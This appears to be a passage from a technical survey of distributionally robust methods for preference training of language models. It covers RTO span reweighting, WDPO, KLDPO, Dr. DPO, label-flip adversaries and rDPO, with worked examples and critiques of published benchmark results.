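Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, let the adversary reweight parts of responses. They start from reinforced token optimization (RTO), a version of PPO that uses a DPO model to reward each token. They split each response into at most eight spans, cutting at tokens the model had given a probability below 5%, and apply KL or chi-squared weights to each span's average PPO loss.

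Their radii are much smaller than most of Mandal and colleagues'. The KL radius is 0.01, which adds about 0.14 standard deviations to the mean loss, and the chi-squared radius is 0.1 (with the divergence defined without the factor of ½), which adds 0.32. For chi-squared, they minimize the mean plus the standard deviation term directly. This takes little compute, but when a span's loss is far enough below the average, its weight turns negative and training increases its loss. At this radius, that takes a loss more than 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so it should be rare.

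On math, with Llama3-8B, the robust versions beat ordinary RTO by up to 5.5 points and didn't fall below it on any of five benchmarks, which included Spanish translations and a changed prompt format. The coding results, with Qwen3-8B, are more mixed:

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.76 | 69.40 | 40.54 |
| Ordinary RTO | 87.80 | 60.60 | 37.84 |
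| RTO with chi-squared weights | 88.41 | 69.00 | 39.96 |
| RTO with KL weights | 85.37 | 70.20 | 40.54 |

The robust versions of RTO beat ordinary RTO by 8 to 10 points on MBPP, but supervised fine-tuning alone does about as well as either of them on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. The robust weights therefore mostly recover performance that ordinary RTO had lost. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the chi-squared version's gain amounts to one problem and the KL version's drop to four.

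A high loss also means something different here than for a reward model. At the start of each PPO update, a token's loss is the negative of its advantage, the estimate of how much better that token was than the policy's usual choice. The spans with the highest losses are therefore those that did worse than expected, and the adversary shifts training from reinforcing good spans toward discouraging bad ones. That could help on reasoning problems, where a single bad step can ruin an answer, even if the test questions are just like the training questions. Robust training took 16 to 17% longer than ordinary RTO.

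## Wasserstein robustness to changed prompts and responses

Suppose a preference dataset contains the prompt "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and users later type "is advil ok on blood thinners". Reweighting the dataset can't produce the second prompt, but a Wasserstein adversary can, by moving the first one far enough. Whether this helps depends on how the developer measures distance, because a poor measure leads to training on changes that users never make.

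### What it costs to move an example

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one into the other by moving probability. For a distance $d$ between examples and an order $p$, it is

$$W_p(P,Q) = \left( \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(z,z') \sim \pi}\left[ d(z,z')^p \right] \right)^{1/p}$$

where the plan $\pi$ sets how much probability moves from each example $z$ in $P$ to each example $z'$ in $Q$. Order 2 makes long moves more expensive than order 1 does. In a dataset of four comparisons, moving one of them by 0.4 uses up a radius of 0.1 under order 1 and 0.2 under order 2. Moving all four by 0.1 uses up 0.1 under both.

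Suppose a linear reward model has a weight vector $w$ of length 3 and gives a margin of $\langle w, x \rangle = 2$, where $x$ is the difference between the two responses' features. If the adversary may move $x$ by 0.2, it does best by moving it directly against $w$, which lowers the margin by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The effective margin is then 1.4, and the logistic loss rises from 0.127 to 0.220.

If every comparison in the dataset looks like this one, the worst-case average loss for a radius of 0.2 under order 2 is also 0.220. Under order 1, the adversary does better by moving 1% of the comparisons by 20 and leaving the rest alone. The margin of the moved comparisons drops to −58, and the average loss rises to 0.71. A few absurd examples can therefore dominate the average loss under order 1, much as a single mislabeled comparison can under total variation.

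Some methods use transport costs without an adversary. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* describes alignment methods that move a model's reward distribution toward a chosen target. These methods don't protect against an unknown shift.

### A price instead of a radius

Searching over all distributions within a radius looks hopeless, but a duality theorem turns it into a separate search for each example:

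$$\max_{Q:\, W_p(Q,\hat P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(z)] = \min_{\gamma \ge 0} \left\{ \gamma \rho^p + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{z'} \left[ \ell(z') - \gamma\, d(z', z_i)^p \right] \right\}$$

Here $\hat P$ is the training data and $\gamma$ sets the penalty for moving examples. The adversary moves each example until moving it further would increase the penalty more than the loss. In the linear example under order 2, the adversary stops at 0.2 when $\gamma$ is about 1.48.

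Jian and Yang choose the penalty $\gamma$ in advance, as is common practice, because they find that searching for the right value at every training step takes too much computation. The radius that training protects against then depends on the model and the data, and it can change during training.

### Gradient penalties and perturbed embeddings

One practical method treats the loss as a straight line near each example. Under order 2, the most that an adversary can then add to the average loss is the radius times the root-mean-square length of the input gradients:

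$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i;\theta) + \rho \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| \nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta) \right\|_2^2}$$

The penalty is large when a small change in the input would change the loss a lot. In the linear example, the gradient has length 3 × σ(−2), or 0.358. The approximation is good for small moves and poor for large ones:

| Radius | Exact worst-case loss | Loss plus gradient penalty |
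|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.146 | 0.145 |
| 0.2 | 0.220 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.306 |
| 1.0 | 1.313 | 0.485 |

The theorem that justifies the penalty has the same limit. Xu and colleagues cite a result by Gao, Chen and Kleywegt that the two objectives agree up to an error of order $1/n$, provided the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. That radius is right for sampling error, which shrinks as the dataset grows. But collecting more comparisons from the same labelers doesn't reduce the difference between them and users in another country. For a fixed shift like this, the gradient penalty is a heuristic, and in the linear example it increasingly understates the danger.

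The other practical method searches for the bad input directly. A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and an adversary can change those numbers smoothly. For each comparison, Jian and Yang do the following:

1. Start with a perturbation $\delta$ of zero on the prompt's embedding.
2. Take several gradient steps that raise the loss minus $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|^2$, and shrink $\delta$ whenever it exceeds a fixed maximum length.
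3. Update the model on the loss at the perturbed prompt.

The method keeps the two responses fixed by assigning an infinite transport cost to changing them. Unlike the gradient penalty, which assumes the loss is linear, this search can account for the loss's curvature, but each step requires another pass through the model. The full method also reweights groups and allows for wrong labels.

### Can it select a different model?

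Under f-divergence DRO, worst-case accuracy ranks models in the same order as ordinary accuracy, but under Wasserstein DRO the two rankings can differ. For example, the linear model above and one with a margin of 1.8 and a weight vector of length 1 both answer correctly. Moving the input by 0.67 is enough to reverse the first model's answer, while reversing the second's takes a move of 1.8. If inputs can move by 1, only the first model fails, even though it has the lower ordinary loss.

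Long training can remove the difference between robust training and ERM. If an adversary can move each example by up to 0.2, it lowers every margin of a linear model by 0.2 times the length of the weight vector $w$. This reduction is the same for all weight vectors of equal length, so the vector that maximizes the smallest margin stays the same. That vector is the max-margin classifier, to which ERM converges. Deep networks are more sensitive to changes in some inputs than in others, so the adversary lowers some margins more, and the two methods can converge to different classifiers.

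### What counts as a small change to a text

*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the form of the uncertainty set, not only its radius, determines which shift a method protects against. It also warns that the transport cost may not match human judgments of similarity, which can happen in several ways with text.

A perturbation of the embeddings can't add, remove or reorder tokens. Translating a prompt into Spanish or rewriting it as a rambling message usually changes the number of tokens, so increasing the radius wouldn't cover these changes. The perturbed embeddings also usually don't correspond to real tokens, so some of the adversarial search is spent on prompts that nobody could type.

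Texts that are close in embedding space can also differ in meaning, because words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences and so have similar embeddings. If the adversary moves "with" toward "without" in the question about ibuprofen, the better response may change, but the method keeps the old label. Training then teaches the model to give the same answer to both questions.

The radius has no natural unit. Doubling all the embeddings and halving the weights applied to them leaves the model's outputs unchanged but halves the input gradients. The same radius can therefore give strong protection on one model and hardly any on another.

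Jian and Yang replaced words in the prompts of their emotion benchmark with synonyms, a test that suits embedding methods better than translation would. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, average accuracy fell by 3.7 points for ordinary DPO, to 83.2%. It rose by 0.2 points for WDPO, to 85.1%, and fell by 1.2 points for the version of their own method that only perturbs prompts, to 84.7%. On LLaMA-3.2-1B, DPO lost 0.9 points and WDPO gained 0.2, leaving both at 87.8%. WDPO was less sensitive to synonyms on both models, but on LLaMA this only made up for its lower accuracy on the original prompts.

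The earlier results mostly favored WDPO on Qwen and DPO on LLaMA, and the full benchmark shows the same pattern. WDPO beats DPO on nine of the ten measures on Qwen but loses on nine on LLaMA. The results have no error bars, so some of this reversal may be noise.

### How WDPO and KLDPO work

Xu and colleagues presented WDPO at NeurIPS 2025, alongside KLDPO, its KL-divergence counterpart. WDPO adds the gradient penalty to the DPO loss. A language model's input is a sequence of integers, and the loss has no gradient with respect to integers, so they take the gradient with respect to the output of the embedding layer. WDPO training needs two gradient computations, one for the penalty and one to update the model, so they trained their largest model only with KLDPO.

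Their code also departs from the formula. Each GPU holds only a few comparisons, and averaging over so few before taking the square root made the penalty noisy. They therefore drop the root and penalize each comparison separately:

$$\ell_{\text{WDPO}}(z_i) = \ell(z_i;\theta) + \rho_o \left\| \nabla_z \ell(z_i;\theta) \right\|_2^2$$

They justify this by noting that $x$ is larger than $\sqrt{x}$ when $x$ is above 1, so the new penalty is an upper bound on the old one. But when the mean squared gradient is below 1, the new penalty is smaller. In the linear example with $\rho_o = 0.2$, it adds 0.026 to the loss, while the original adds 0.072.

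The dual form gives a better justification for the squared gradient penalty. With a penalty of $\gamma$ per squared unit of distance and a linear loss, the adversary's best move adds $\|\nabla_z \ell\|^2 / (4\gamma)$. Setting $\rho_o = 0.005$ therefore corresponds to $\gamma = 50$, not to letting inputs move by 0.005.

Xu and colleagues want WDPO to protect against users whose preferences differ from the labelers', and their theoretical uncertainty set includes changes to the labels. But WDPO's gradient penalty perturbs only the embeddings and never switches which response is preferred. If WDPO helps when preferences shift, it does so indirectly, by making the policy less sensitive or more cautious.

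KLDPO keeps the examples and applies the exponential KL weights, with a temperature $\tau$. Xu and colleagues gather the losses from all GPUs before computing the weights, again to reduce noise. The temperatures they use have very different effects. On the LLaMA models they set $\beta = 0.01$, which keeps the margins small. If two comparisons have margins of 0.1 and −0.1, their losses differ by 0.1. The harder one then gets 2.7 times as much weight at $\tau = 0.1$, and about 500 million times as much at $\tau = 0.005$. At the lower temperature, once the margins have spread out this far, KLDPO is close to training on one comparison from each batch of 128.

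### Tests with a designed preference shift

Two of the three experiments by Xu and colleagues train on one mixture of preferences and test on others.

The smaller one uses GPT-2 and a dataset of short texts labeled by emotion. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to score texts for five emotions and used its scores for fear and anger as rewards. They took the first four tokens of each text as a prompt, generated two completions, and drew the preference label from the Bradley-Terry model. They trained with a reward of 10% anger and 90% fear, then varied the share of anger from 0 to 100% in testing. They repeated the experiment with the two scores multiplied instead of added.

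Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the test reward moved toward anger. The performance of WDPO and KLDPO stayed roughly constant, and both beat DPO under the shift. Xu and colleagues show these results only in plots.

One would also expect a level curve from a policy that has moved less toward fearful text and so keeps more of whatever anger the original model expressed. All the runs used $\beta = 0.1$, and ordinary DPO with a higher $\beta$ might also have produced a level curve.

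The larger experiment uses LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities such as honesty and verbosity. Xu and colleagues generated two responses to each prompt in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, and labeled them using an equal mixture of two ArmoRM scores. They repeated this for three pairs of scores, trained for four epochs, and tested each policy on five scores. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five scores in all three settings, again according to plots. In further runs, they varied the mixture at test time. The robust methods clearly outperformed DPO at both extremes for one pair of scores, and WDPO was especially stable for another.

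In one of the three main settings, the training labels came from HelpSteer correctness and HelpSteer helpfulness, which are also two of the five test scores. The robust policies beat DPO on both, and therefore on the mixture they were trained for. That mixture involves no preference shift, so protection against one can't explain the gain. More likely, ordinary DPO was trained for too long or with poor settings, which could also explain part of its deficit on the other scores.

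### The leaderboard tests

The third experiment doesn't deliberately shift preferences. Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt, paired the responses with the highest and lowest overall ArmoRM scores, and tested the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its six benchmarks measure general ability, and their answers don't depend on whose preferences one adopts. They cover following precise instructions (IFEval), mixed reasoning (BBH), hard mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about long stories (MuSR) and broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro).

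The table gives scores in percent. It also includes the ordinary DPO runs of Jian and Yang, who trained the same three models for one epoch on responses that ArmoRM also scored.

| Model and training | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 48 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| 1B, WDPO, ρₒ = 0.005 | 49 | 35 | 9 | 25 | 33 | 19 |
| 1B, WDPO, ρₒ = 0.01 | 52 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
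| 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.1 | 53 | 36 | 8 | 25 | 33 | 18 |
| 1B, KLDPO, τ = 0.05 | 56 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
| 1B, DPO by Jian and Yang | 51.3 | 35.6 | 8.1 | 23.2 | 31.6 | 20.0 |
| 3B, DPO | 55 | 45 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, WDPO, ρₒ = 0.005 | 62 | 45 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 74 | 46 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| 3B, DPO by Jian and Yang | 61.5 | 45.2 | 21.4 | 28.0 | 37.5 | 31.2 |
| 8B, DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 |
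| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.01 | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 |
| 8B, KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | 72 | 51 | 24 | 29 | 34 | 37 |
| 8B, DPO by Jian and Yang | 75.4 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 30.0 | 38.0 | 36.8 |

On the 8B model, KLDPO beats the corresponding ordinary DPO run by 10 to 13 points on IFEval and by about 20 on MATH, but its MuSR score falls from 44% to between 34% and 36%. Most of that loss comes from two of the three MuSR subtasks, tracking where objects are (from 40% to 26%) and assigning people to teams (from 35% to between 24% and 28%). On the 1B model, both robust methods gain on IFEval and lose a little on GPQA and MuSR. On the 3B model, WDPO gains 7 points on IFEval, and its other scores change little.

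The gains on the 8B model probably come from a bad baseline. The DPO run on that model scored 3% on MATH, below the 8% of the much smaller models. Training for four epochs instead of two lowered its IFEval score from 62% to 53%, so ordinary DPO was apparently damaging the model. Jian and Yang's DPO run on the same model scored 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on MATH, close to the KLDPO results. The two papers used different training data and settings, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that careful tuning of ordinary DPO can recover most of the gain. On the 3B model, KLDPO still scores 12 points higher on IFEval than Jian and Yang's DPO, and that gain is harder to attribute to a bad baseline.

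Xu and colleagues report no error bars for their experiments. Their leaderboard tables also omit the models' scores before preference training, so the tables don't show directly whether KLDPO added ability or only avoided losing it.

### An independent retest

Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, used WDPO and KLDPO as baselines for their own method. They repeated the emotion experiment and found only modest improvements over DPO.

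They also ran a test with a real change of dataset. They trained on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM labels and tested on HH-RLHF, whose prompts, responses and labels all come from elsewhere. The score is the percentage of test pairs on which training raised the preferred response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's:

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
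| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |

All four differences favor the robust methods, by 1.3 to 2.5 points. If the margins are standard errors of independent runs, the largest difference is about 1.3 standard errors and the others are less than one. These results are the best evidence that the two methods help on data from a different source, and they suggest the effect is small.

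### How fast the estimates converge

A robust method might also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the error between the parameters each method finds from $n$ comparisons and those it would find from unlimited data. The bound shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO but as $n^{-1/4}$ for WDPO and KLDPO, so halving it takes 4 times as many comparisons for DPO and 16 times as many for the robust methods. These results assume log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a linear function of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt.

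These are upper bounds, so they don't show that the robust methods learn more slowly. The difference comes from the proofs. For DPO, Xu and colleagues use a simple formula for the gradient of the loss to bound it at the best parameters. They can't use that formula for the robust loss because the worst-case distribution changes with the parameters. Instead, they show that the robust loss on the sample is within order $n^{-1/2}$ of its true value. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the best parameters, so a loss gap of order $n^{-1/2}$ allows a parameter error of order $n^{-1/4}$. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof would give a faster rate.

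Sahu and Wells found that the bound on the loss holds for parameters chosen in advance, but the proof applies it to parameters fitted to the data. Closing this gap requires a bound that holds for all parameters at once, which they give for their own method.

They then prove the faster $n^{-1/2}$ rate, up to logarithmic factors, for that method under both Wasserstein and KL uncertainty sets. The method replaces the DPO loss with a squared loss on reward differences. In the introduction they also state the result for WDPO and KLDPO, but in the discussion and conclusion they only conjecture that the same analysis would work for DPO under certain conditions. The slow rate therefore looks more like a limit of the first proof than a consequence of robustness, although nobody seems to have settled the question for WDPO itself. In their October 2026 paper, Jian and Yang still prove only $n^{-1/4}$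 for their own Wasserstein version of DPO.

Another weakness of the robust bounds is that KLDPO's contains the factor $e^{L/\tau}$, where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $\tau$ is the smallest temperature. With a loss of 1 and a temperature of 0.005, that factor is $e^{200}$, so the bound is useless at the settings Xu and colleagues used on their larger models.

WDPO's bound requires the training comparisons to vary in every feature direction, even after the adversary has moved them. Suppose there are 4,096 features, each response's feature vector has length at most 1, and the adversary's radius is an order-2 Wasserstein distance in feature space. In at least one direction, the comparisons then have a root-mean-square spread of at most 2/√4096, or about 0.03. If the radius is larger than that spread, the adversary can remove all variation in that direction, and the guarantee no longer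 applies.

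## Noisy preference labels

Worst-case training gives more weight to any comparison with a high loss, whether it is a rare case that the model has yet to learn or a wrong label. Even perfect knowledge of people's preferences wouldn't always settle which it is. Suppose 88% of judges prefer the first response (a true margin of 2), random flips affect 10% of the labels, and one label favors the second response. The chance that this label is a flip is

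$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.88}{0.1 \times 0.88 + 0.9 \times 0.12} \approx 0.45$$

so it is slightly more likely to be an honest minority vote. At a true margin of 5, the chance of a flip rises to 94%. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general limit. With one label per comparison and even odds beforehand, the best possible test for a flip is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$, or 12% at a margin of 2. Finding every flip among $n$ comparisons takes margins of about $\log n$, which is 13 for a dataset of 400,000.

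Collecting more labels can help with problems that a better loss can't fix. A developer can sample a few hundred of the highest-loss comparisons and ask careful labelers to judge them again. If the labelers reverse most of the original labels, the dataset needs a method that handles label noise, and worst-case weights would do harm.

### Dropping the hardest examples first

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed in *DORO* how badly label errors can hurt DRO. They used COMPAS, a dataset of 5,049 training examples for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. CVaR and chi-squared DRO both did worse than ERM, and their accuracy was unstable during training. After the researchers removed 1,000 examples on which ERM had a high loss, both robust methods became stable and accurate. They then flipped 20% of the remaining labels, which barely affected ERM but badly hurt both robust methods.

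Their remedy, DORO, drops the share $\epsilon$ of each batch with the highest losses and takes the worst case over the rest. It raised the worst group's accuracy on all three datasets they tried:

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
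| Chi-squared DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO's best $\epsilon$ on CelebA was 0.5%, and the smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data. Discarding slightly more data could therefore remove the group that DRO is supposed to protect, and worst-group accuracy did fall when $\epsilon$ was too large. Choosing the settings also required group labels in the validation set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's filter is a heuristic with no guarantee of convergence, and that it can fail even at estimating a mean.

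*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the filter as an "optimistic" layer on top of the worst case. A popular method for preference data has only the optimistic layer.

### Dr. DPO gives hard pairs less weight

*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents Dr. DPO as DRO for DPO, and later papers do the same. Its objective uses the distribution $Q$, within a KL radius of the data, that maximizes the average of $\log \sigma(m)$. Since $\log \sigma(m)$ is the log-likelihood, or minus the loss, this $Q$ is the distribution on which the model does best, whereas DRO uses the one on which it does worst.

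The weights follow from the earlier KL derivation with $-\ell_i$ in place of $\ell_i$. With a temperature $\beta'$,

$$q_i = \frac{e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\beta'}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\right)$$

The paper's loss, gradient and code all have this sign. On the earlier batch with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.4, Dr. DPO with a temperature of 0.5 gives the pair with the highest loss 3% of the weight, while KL-robust training gives it 78%. For large $\beta'$, the Dr. DPO loss is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta'$, so it rewards the spread in losses that DRO penalizes.

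Wu and colleagues give an example with one correct pair, whose loss is 0.1, and one flipped pair, whose loss is 1.0. At $\beta' = 0.1$, the flipped pair's weight is almost zero. They describe this weighting as "a worst-case distribution" even though it lowers the total loss from 1.1 to 0.2. The proof of their generalization bound has a related problem, because it bounds the average log-likelihood from above, and therefore the loss from below, while a robustness guarantee needs an upper bound on the loss.

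Whatever its name, the method makes sense for noisy labels. At the default setting, $\beta' = 1$, the term $e^{-\ell}$ is just $\sigma(m)$, so training maximizes the average probability that the model gives to the observed labels. If random flips occur at a rate $\varepsilon$, a comparison contributes on average

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)$$

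As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the same model maximizes this average with noisy labels as with clean ones. The ordinary logistic loss lacks this property.

A drawback of Dr. DPO is that a correct label has almost no effect when the model gets the case badly wrong. Before rescaling, a comparison's weight in the gradient is $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.25 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of −5. Dr. DPO also exaggerates majority preferences. If 70% of judges prefer a response, the loss-minimizing margin is 0.85 under the ordinary loss, 1.69 under Dr. DPO with $\beta' = 2$, and unlimited at $\beta' = 1$. Its description as a DRO method is therefore not a reason to choose it to protect a minority of users.

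Wu and colleagues also argue that ordinary DPO is already a form of DRO over responses, with a lower $\beta$ corresponding to a larger radius. That maximization again favors high reward, so it isn't adversarial either. Their experiments do support using a lower $\beta$ when the reference policy is worse. When they trained the reference policy partly on rejected responses, the best $\beta$ for DPO fell, presumably because there is less reason to stay close to a worse policy.

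### How Dr. DPO performs

The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, for one epoch on the about 170,000 dialogues of HH-RLHF, with a growing share of flipped labels. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the model's response over the dataset's preferred one.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, Dr. DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63 | 66.22 | 54.36 | 56.67 |
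| 10% | 62.27 | 65.38 | – | – |
| 20% | 61.28 | 64.19 | – | – |
| 30% | 58.54 | 62.65 | – | – |
| 40% | 55.23 | 58.83 | 49.00 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO's lead in accuracy is 2.6 points without added flips and 2.9 to 4.1 points with them. Wu and colleagues plausibly attribute the 2.6-point lead to errors already in HH-RLHF. At 40% flips, Dr. DPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 7.96 against 8.32, so the gain doesn't come from moving further from that policy. On the larger Llama-2-13B, Dr. DPO's win rate was 63.67%, against 59.05% for DPO.

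The win rates are harder to trust. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped, even though random flips can't add information. The paper gives no error bars, so the rise may reflect variation between runs.

These results also conflict with those of Mandal and colleagues, whose total variation weights raised DPO's accuracy on familiar data by giving hard pairs *more* weight. Two opposite changes to the weights have thus both beaten ordinary DPO without any distribution shift. The datasets differ in how noisy they are, but part of at least one gain probably comes from a poorly tuned DPO baseline.

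Dr. DPO does poorly under distribution shift. On Jian and Yang's emotion benchmark, it scored below ordinary DPO on 8 of 10 measures with Qwen and on all 10 with LLaMA, where it trailed by 1.9 to 5.2 points. This would be expected from a method that gives less weight to hard cases.

### An adversary that can only flip labels

DRO can also address preference noise directly, by letting the adversary change the labels and nothing else. Jian and Yang include such an adversary in their method. For each comparison it may flip up to a fraction $\rho$ of the label's probability. If it flips a fraction $q$, the expected loss is $(1-q)\,\ell(m) + q\,\ell(-m)$. For the logistic loss, $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$, so the expected loss simplifies to $\ell(m) + qm$. The adversary flips as much as it can when the margin is positive and nothing when it is negative, which gives

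$$\ell_{\text{flip}}(m) = \ell(m) + \rho \max(m, 0)$$

At a positive margin the slope is $-\sigma(-m) + \rho$, which is zero when $\sigma(-m) = \rho$. The best margin is therefore

$$m^* = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

for any $\rho$ between 0 and one half. It is about 2.2 at $\rho = 0.1$ and 4.6 at $\rho = 0.01$, and from $\rho = 0.5$ upward it is zero. The ordinary loss on a single label has no such stopping point.

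This robust loss is nearly the same as label smoothing, a standard regularizer that treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The smoothed loss is $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m$. With $\varepsilon = \rho$, the two losses are identical at every positive margin and have the same minimum. They differ only on pairs that the model ranks wrongly, where smoothing has a slightly smaller gradient (0.78 against 0.88 in magnitude at a margin of −2, with $\rho = 0.1$). The robust method is therefore, for practical purposes, ERM with label smoothing, and a paper that proposes it should use label smoothing as a baseline, which Jian and Yang don't do.

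The limit on the margin is also looser than it seems, because in DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 2.2 multiplies the odds between the two responses by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion.

Jian and Yang's results look more like the effect of general regularization than protection against changed preferences. On Qwen, their label-flip version beat DPO's average accuracy by 0.4 points under a preference shift, but by 1.0 under a group shift and 1.1 under a prompt shift. Without a shift, it lost 1.2 points. On the leaderboard models, adding the label-flip penalty to the rest of their method raised the IFEval score by 2.0 to 2.3 points at the best radius for each model and changed the other scores by at most 1.6. On the 8B model, the IFEval gain appeared at $\rho = 0.005$ and was gone at 0.01.

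### Correcting for a known flip rate

Random flips make the observed majority smaller than the real one, so ordinary training already learns margins that are too small. A penalty on positive margins shrinks them further. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct in the other direction. If flips occur at a known rate $\varepsilon$, their method, rDPO, uses the loss

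$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m$$

On average, rDPO's corrected loss on noisy labels equals the ordinary loss on clean ones. A label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$, so averaging over the two cases gives $\ell(m)$ a coefficient of $\left((1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\right)/(1-2\varepsilon) = 1$, and the terms in $\ell(-m)$ cancel. Label smoothing adds $\varepsilon m$ to the ordinary loss, whereas rDPO subtracts a larger multiple of $m$.

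Suppose 90% of judges prefer a response and 10% of the labels are flips. The response then gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the labels. If the whole dataset looks like this pair, a flexible model learns these margins:

| Training | Best margin |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, clean labels | 2.20 |
| Ordinary loss, noisy labels | 1.52 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 1.13 |
| Label-flip adversary, ρ = 0.1 | 1.04 |
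| Total variation DRO, ρ = 0.1 | 0.94 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 3.03 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | No limit |

All the methods favor the same response, so they have the same accuracy on this pair. In DPO, the margin and $\beta$ together determine the policy. Ordinary DPO on the noisy labels with $\beta = 0.069$ gives the same policy here as rDPO with $\beta = 0.1$. As with robust DPO, a fair test of rDPO needs a baseline with a tuned $\beta$.

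rDPO has two costs. It needs more data, by a factor of about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ according to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, which is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate and 25 at 40%. It can also overfit. With only one label for a pair, the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows, and the pull on the model never drops below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At a 40% flip rate that floor is 2, so every comparison pulls with a strength between 2 and 3, whether the model ranks it correctly or not. The correction only works as an average over many similar comparisons.

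Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for DPO with label smoothing and 0.99 for rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. When they instead trained a reward model and then used PPO, smoothing and the correction both raised the reward, from 0.78 with the ordinary loss to 0.87 and 0.94 respectively.

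The flip rate is unknown in real data, so the rDPO experiments on HH-RLHF tested assumed rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy. On Llama-2-7B, rDPO then improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for smoothing. Wu and colleagues also found that smoothing lowered DPO's win rate by about 3 points, both with and without added flips, and hardly changed its accuracy. In their tests, rDPO was 0.5 to 2.0 points more accurate than DPO at every flip rate, but 1.7 to 2.7 points less accurate than Dr. DPO.

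### Errors that follow a pattern

Labelers' mistakes are rarely random. If tired labelers tend to pick the shorter response, most labels on some pairs may be wrong, and no correction for random flips can recover the real preference. In a poisoning test, Jian and Yang found that rDPO did best against random flips but not against an attacker who chose which pairs to flip.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests this kind of error by flipping preference labels based on length, which teaches the model that shorter is better. Its method gives less weight to pairs with fragile margins, which were more often mislabeled in its tests. On Pythia-2.8B, the method beat methods designed for noisy labels under both random and length-dependent flips.

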